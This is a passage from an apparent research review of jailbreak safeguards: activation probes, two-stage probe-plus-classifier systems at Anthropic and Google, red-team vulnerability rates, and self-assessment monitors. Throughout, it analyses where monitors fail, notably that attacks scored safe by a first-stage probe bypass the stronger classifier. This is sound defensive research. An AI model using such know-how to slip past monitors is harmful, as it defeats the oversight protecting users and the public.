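Results on CodeAttack improved least, and its prompts still looked benign along both directions after training. *HARC* says this is because the loss has almost no gradient, and so almost no effect, for activations at right angles to the two directions. This seems mistaken, because for an activation of a given length, the gradient of a cosine is largest at right angles. A likelier reason is that the training data contained no CodeAttack prompts, and what the model learned from other harmful requests didn't carry over to requests disguised as code. If so, adding such prompts to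 the training data might help.

### Would coupling make the safeguards less independent?

Coupling the harm and refusal directions is meant to ensure that an attack can't suppress one without suppressing the other. This makes the model harder to jailbreak. But an attack that does succeed is more likely to have lowered the harm reading too, and a probe that depends on that reading would miss it.

No one seems to have measured this trade-off directly. *HARC* doesn't test a separate probe or count joint failures, and Karne measured the overlap in a released model but didn't compare it before and after such training. The concern is therefore an inference from how the activations change.

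After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers and later ones. DAN and PAIR prompts had moved closer to plain harmful requests, while CodeAttack prompts stayed among the benign ones. A refitted harm probe should therefore catch more PAIR prompts, but the model now refuses most of those anyway.

Suppose there are 100 prompts of each type. Before coupling, the model answers 50 of each, and a harm probe flags every DAN prompt and misses all the others. After coupling, the model answers only 40 CodeAttack prompts, and the probe misses only CodeAttack. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of the activations.

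| | Before coupling | After coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model answers | 150 | 40 |
| Answered requests the probe flags | 50 | 0 |
| Joint failures | 100 | 40 |
| Probe's miss rate on all requests | 67% | 33% |
| Probe's miss rate on answered requests | 67% | 100% |

Before coupling, the probe's misses were independent of the model's failures to refuse. Afterwards, the probe misses every jailbreak that the model answers, so it adds no protection beyond the model's refusals, even though its overall miss rate has halved. The system is still safer, because the number of jailbreaks that get past both has fallen from 100 to 40.

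Placing the probe in an earlier layer might keep it partly independent of refusal. Coupling barely changed the layers before the trained ones, so a probe there should keep most of whatever separation it already had. Most of those layers might suit a probe in Qwen, but in Llama the ones around layer 12 would be a poor choice because the two directions are closely aligned there.

A researcher could test this fairly simply by running the same jailbreaks on a model before and after coupling, refitting the probe each time, and comparing the cases where both the probe and refusal fail. The test should include attacks designed to suppress both directions at once, which *HARC* did not try.

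## What do deployed systems show about combining probes with text classifiers?

Most of the probes described so far are simple and were trained on small open models to detect every kind of harm. Companies that run probes on commercial models usually train each probe to detect one kind of harm and pair it with text classifiers. These companies seldom report whether the model would have refused the prompts its probe catches.

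Cunningham and colleagues came close to testing whether probes and refusals fail on the same jailbreaks in their 2025 study of monitors that use little compute. They trained probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. About 2,500 of their test prompts came from red-teamers, people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards, and a text classifier had labeled the reply to each of these prompts as harmful. If a probe tends to fail where refusals fail, it should miss an unusually large share of these prompts.

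The two better probes performed about as well as a text classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. One used the activation at the end of an added instruction to say whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. The other used the highest value of a running average, in which each token's value is half its own score plus half the previous token's value. A probe that used the plain average of the token scores did worse than a text classifier 0.6% of the protected model's size. If two neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0, the running average peaks at 0.675, while the plain average is 0.0018.

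However, the red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models, and the probes used activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. A prompt that gets past one model's refusals might not get past another's, so a high probe score on it doesn't show that a probe still works when its own model stops refusing. The red-teamers also didn't know about the probes and were trying to get past text classifiers, so their prompts may be harder for text classifiers than for probes. The main results combine these prompts with about 4,000 synthetic ones, so they don't give a miss rate for the prompts that had worked.

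### How a weak first stage can improve a strong second one

Cunningham and colleagues also tested detectors in pairs. The first detector used little compute and screened every prompt. The second, a text classifier that used much more, checked only prompts that scored above a low threshold. If the first uses 0.1% as much compute as the protected model, the second uses as much as the model, and 5% of harmless prompts reach the second, then screening a harmless prompt takes on average 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the model's compute. The best pairs performed about as well as the text classifier alone and used less than a tenth of the compute.

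Some pairs even did slightly better than the compute-intensive classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two detectors' errors were uncorrelated. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 20 of 10,000 harmless prompts and catches 95 of 100 harmful ones. A probe in front of it forwards 10% of the harmless prompts and 99% of the harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags about 2 harmless prompts and still catches about 94 harmful ones. The operator can then lower the classifier's threshold until the pair wrongly flags 20 harmless prompts again, and the pair will probably catch more harmful prompts than the classifier did alone.

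This gain comes from fewer false alarms. A probe and a classifier could wrongly flag different harmless prompts and still miss the same jailbreaks, so the result isn't good evidence that their misses are independent. Cunningham and colleagues warned that the improvement might not hold up against attackers, because a prompt that the first stage confidently scores as safe never reaches the stronger classifier.

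### The system built for Claude Sonnet 4.5

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also has two stages. It replaced a system with one text classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these original classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If the classifiers never made a failed attack succeed, their conditional miss rate was 4.4/86, meaning they missed about 5% of the attacks that Claude would have answered without them.

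Red-teamers later found attacks in which the prompt and the reply each looked harmless when judged alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. It had fewer serious failures per attempt but cost 50% more to run.

In the production system, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations scores every exchange while the model is replying. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

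0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score).

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the exchange classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues reported the same compute and refusal figures in their January preprint and in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The preprint also includes a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a 0.036% refusal rate, but those figures are for an intermediate system with two text classifiers and no probe.

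### Do the probe and the classifier miss different attacks?

Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on the roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges described earlier, with every detector set to the same false-alarm rate. The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It nearly matched the Haiku classifier and beat a text classifier about a third of Haiku's size, although it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked substantially better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers.

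The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores had with each other, even though the probe was trained on labels from a text classifier. The probe seems to have learned something from the activations that it didn't need in order to match those labels.

Two detectors with a low rank correlation could still miss the same attacks, because they could rank the obvious attacks quite differently and give their lowest scores to the same hundred. The benefit from combining the scores is better evidence that they miss different attacks, because it requires one detector to score high on some attacks that the other would have let through. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for the test, but equal weights were nearly as good, so this probably matters little.

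The attack on unprotected Vicuna got 76 prompts past the model's refusals, and a middle-layer probe would have stopped only one of them. Anthropic's argument that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output therefore doesn't hold for probes in general, though it may hold for a probe on every layer of Claude.

The 1.4% figure appears to be a joint failure rate, since an attack counted as successful only if the reply was harmful and the probe never flagged the exchange. If the percentage is of all 7,000 exchanges, there were about 98 joint failures. Whether the probe and the refusals tend to fail together depends on how many replies were harmful. Those 98 failures would mean the probe missed 14% of harmful replies if there were 700, or 2.8% if there were 3,500.

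### When the classifier runs only on what the probe passes on

Jailbreaks that get past both the model's refusal and the probe do the most harm in a two-stage system, because the text classifier never checks what the probe misses. Suppose a model answers 100 jailbreaks, and the text classifier catches 90% of those it checks, regardless of their probe scores. The table shows how many get through.

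| Arrangement | Probe misses 5 of the 100 | Probe misses 40 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier alone | 10 | 10 |
| Both judge everything, and either can block | 0.5 | 4 |
| Classifier judges only what the probe passes on | 14.5 | 46 |

In the last row, every jailbreak that the probe misses gets through, plus a tenth of the rest. Even with a perfect classifier, the 5 or 40 jailbreaks that the probe misses would still get through. Adding the probe makes the system safer when it runs alongside the classifier but less safe when it runs in front.

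The weighted final score makes the system depend even more on the probe. Suppose the system blocks exchanges with a final score above 0, and a jailbreak lowers the probe's score to −2, which is still high enough to send the exchange to the classifier. If the classifier's score is 2, the final score is −1.1 + 0.9 = −0.2, so the system allows a reply that the classifier alone would have blocked.

This arrangement is workable because the probe's threshold can be very low. An exchange that scores above it uses some extra computation, which is less harmful than wrongly denying a user an answer. The relevant miss rate is therefore the one at a false positive rate of about 5.5%, rather than 0.1%. The lower threshold lets the probe catch more attacks, but possibly not enough. At a 5% false positive rate, Tehabsim and colleagues' Llama-3 probe still missed about a third of the attacks, and Karne's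 probe missed a larger share of answered requests even at 10%.

Anthropic's probe has other advantages over those two. It uses every layer, covers only a few kinds of weapons, and keeps scoring as the reply grows, so an exchange that starts below the threshold can cross it once harmful text appears. An operator could measure how much these advantages help by running the text classifier on all red-team attempts, including those the probe would not normally pass to it, and counting the harmful replies that only the classifier flags.

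### What the red-teamers found

Red-teamers attacked each of Anthropic's systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
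|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two text classifiers in stages | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The system with the probe had the lowest rate. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that produced answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

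Finding only one vulnerability doesn't show that the probe made the system stronger. At the rate for the two text classifiers, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and red-teamers would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because red-teamers build on what has already worked. The results do show that replacing the first text classifier with a probe cut the system's compute about eightfold with no visible loss of protection.

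The guarded models also differed, so some of the improvement could come from better refusals. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that such differences matter much, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the system is. But the counts don't separate the attempts that Claude refused from those that the probe or the classifier stopped.

A paid programme for outside attackers can also miss jailbreaks. Participants found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions from the system with two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks as complete the company's goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants together. The comparison covered bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers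 between April and September 2026. A system that held up against human red-teamers in 2025 may therefore face a much stronger search for jailbreaks now.

### Google's probes on unfamiliar kinds of input

A probe's miss rate can depend a lot on the form of the input, as Kramár and colleagues found with the probes they built for Gemini. They trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the prompt alone, then tested them on types of input that mostly differed from the training data. For comparison, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose activations the probes used, to classify the same prompts as text. The table gives the share of attacks each method missed.

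| Attack prompts | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Published jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Requests rewritten as narratives | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The selected probe is nonlinear. It passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. This design solved the problem with long prompts, which ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. All three methods wrongly flagged about 1% or less of ordinary short prompts, but 7% to 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks.

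Surprisingly, the selected probe missed fewer requests with a published jailbreak applied than without one, perhaps because the added text itself looks suspicious. It missed more requests when they were rewritten as narratives. The narrative set comes closest to requests that a model answers, because an automated judge checked that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful replies. The check was meant to confirm that rewriting hadn't made the requests harmless, and the paper doesn't use it to measure refusal. The probe missed twice as many narratives as Gemini did, so a text classifier should help most on narratives and on conversations that turn harmful gradually.

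Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe alone classified prompts with very low or very high scores, and Gemini classified the rest, about 8%. The combination had a lower error than Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so fewer false alarms could account for much of the improvement, but they also report that the combination missed fewer attacks.

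An attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the text classifier, as in Anthropic's system. Attackers can weaken a probe by targeting it directly, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Would a classifier from another pretraining run fail on different prompts?

In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the protected model and the text classifier, whereas Anthropic guarded Sonnet with a classifier built from Haiku. A classifier built from the protected model might fail on the same jailbreaks as that model, even if it computes its own activations. The main result of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives some idea of how large this effect could be.

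Chang and colleagues safety-trained two copies of each of their 75 pretrained models on the same examples in different orders, for a total of 150 models. They drew 20 replies from every model to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model didn't refuse. They then measured how well these rates agreed between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from using only 20 replies.

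| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that reliably work on one model and also on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 59% |

Here, a prompt works reliably if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. Two models built from the same pretraining run are vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks. A new run on the same data noticeably changes which jailbreaks work, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original random seed, the correlation was still only 0.844, so most of the agreement comes from sharing the finished pretrained model.

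By analogy, a text classifier from a separate pretraining run should be less likely to miss the jailbreaks that a model answers. The gain might be modest, because a correlation of 0.811 is still high. The tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model worked 93% as often on models from other runs. Some jailbreaks are strong against every model, and some requests are easy to get answered. Runs differ more clearly in which combinations of jailbreak and request work. The jailbreak template that worked best on one model was also the best on another model from the same run 67% of the time, but only 27% of the time when the other model came from a different run with the same data.

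These correlations are between refusals, but a text classifier is trained to label text instead of answering it. That training could change which prompts it fails on, even if it starts from the same pretrained model. Chang and colleagues also used models with at most a billion parameters. A direct test would fine-tune two text classifiers, one from the protected model's pretraining run and one from another run, and compare how many jailbreaks each misses among those the protected model answers.

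Anthropic's correlations suggest that how closely two detectors agree may depend more on what kind of detectors they are than on which models they came from. Its two text classifiers came from different models, yet their scores agreed more with each other than the probe's scores did with the Haiku classifier's. The perplexity check described earlier differs even more from a probe because it doesn't assess harm at all, and it caught suffix attacks that probes missed.

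### Asking the protected model about its own conversation

Anthropic has also deployed a monitor that depends on the protected model even more than a probe does. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this monitor, which gives Claude a short instruction after each reply to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This adds little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

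With a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those figures measure agreement with another detector, so they leave out any conversation that both missed. The jailbreak also remains in the conversation when Claude assesses it, and might influence the assessment as it influenced the reply. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which suggests that a monitor can detect misuse that other methods miss even when it shares the whole network with the model it protects.

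These records could also help show whether probes fail on the same jailbreaks that stop Claude from refusing. Each record includes whether Claude refused, so an operator could use a strong text classifier to judge which real conversations were harmful, then compare the probe's miss rate on the harmful ones Claude refused with its miss rate on the harmful ones Claude answered.

Interest in monitoring activations is also growing because of concern about monitors that rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this concern had increased at Anthropic because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.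 They are aimed largely at misbehaviour by the model itself, so this assessment doesn't cover the linear probes that screen for weapons requests. Anthropic doesn't rely on those probes alone either. In the system built for Sonnet 4.5, a high probe score triggers a second check by a text classifier.
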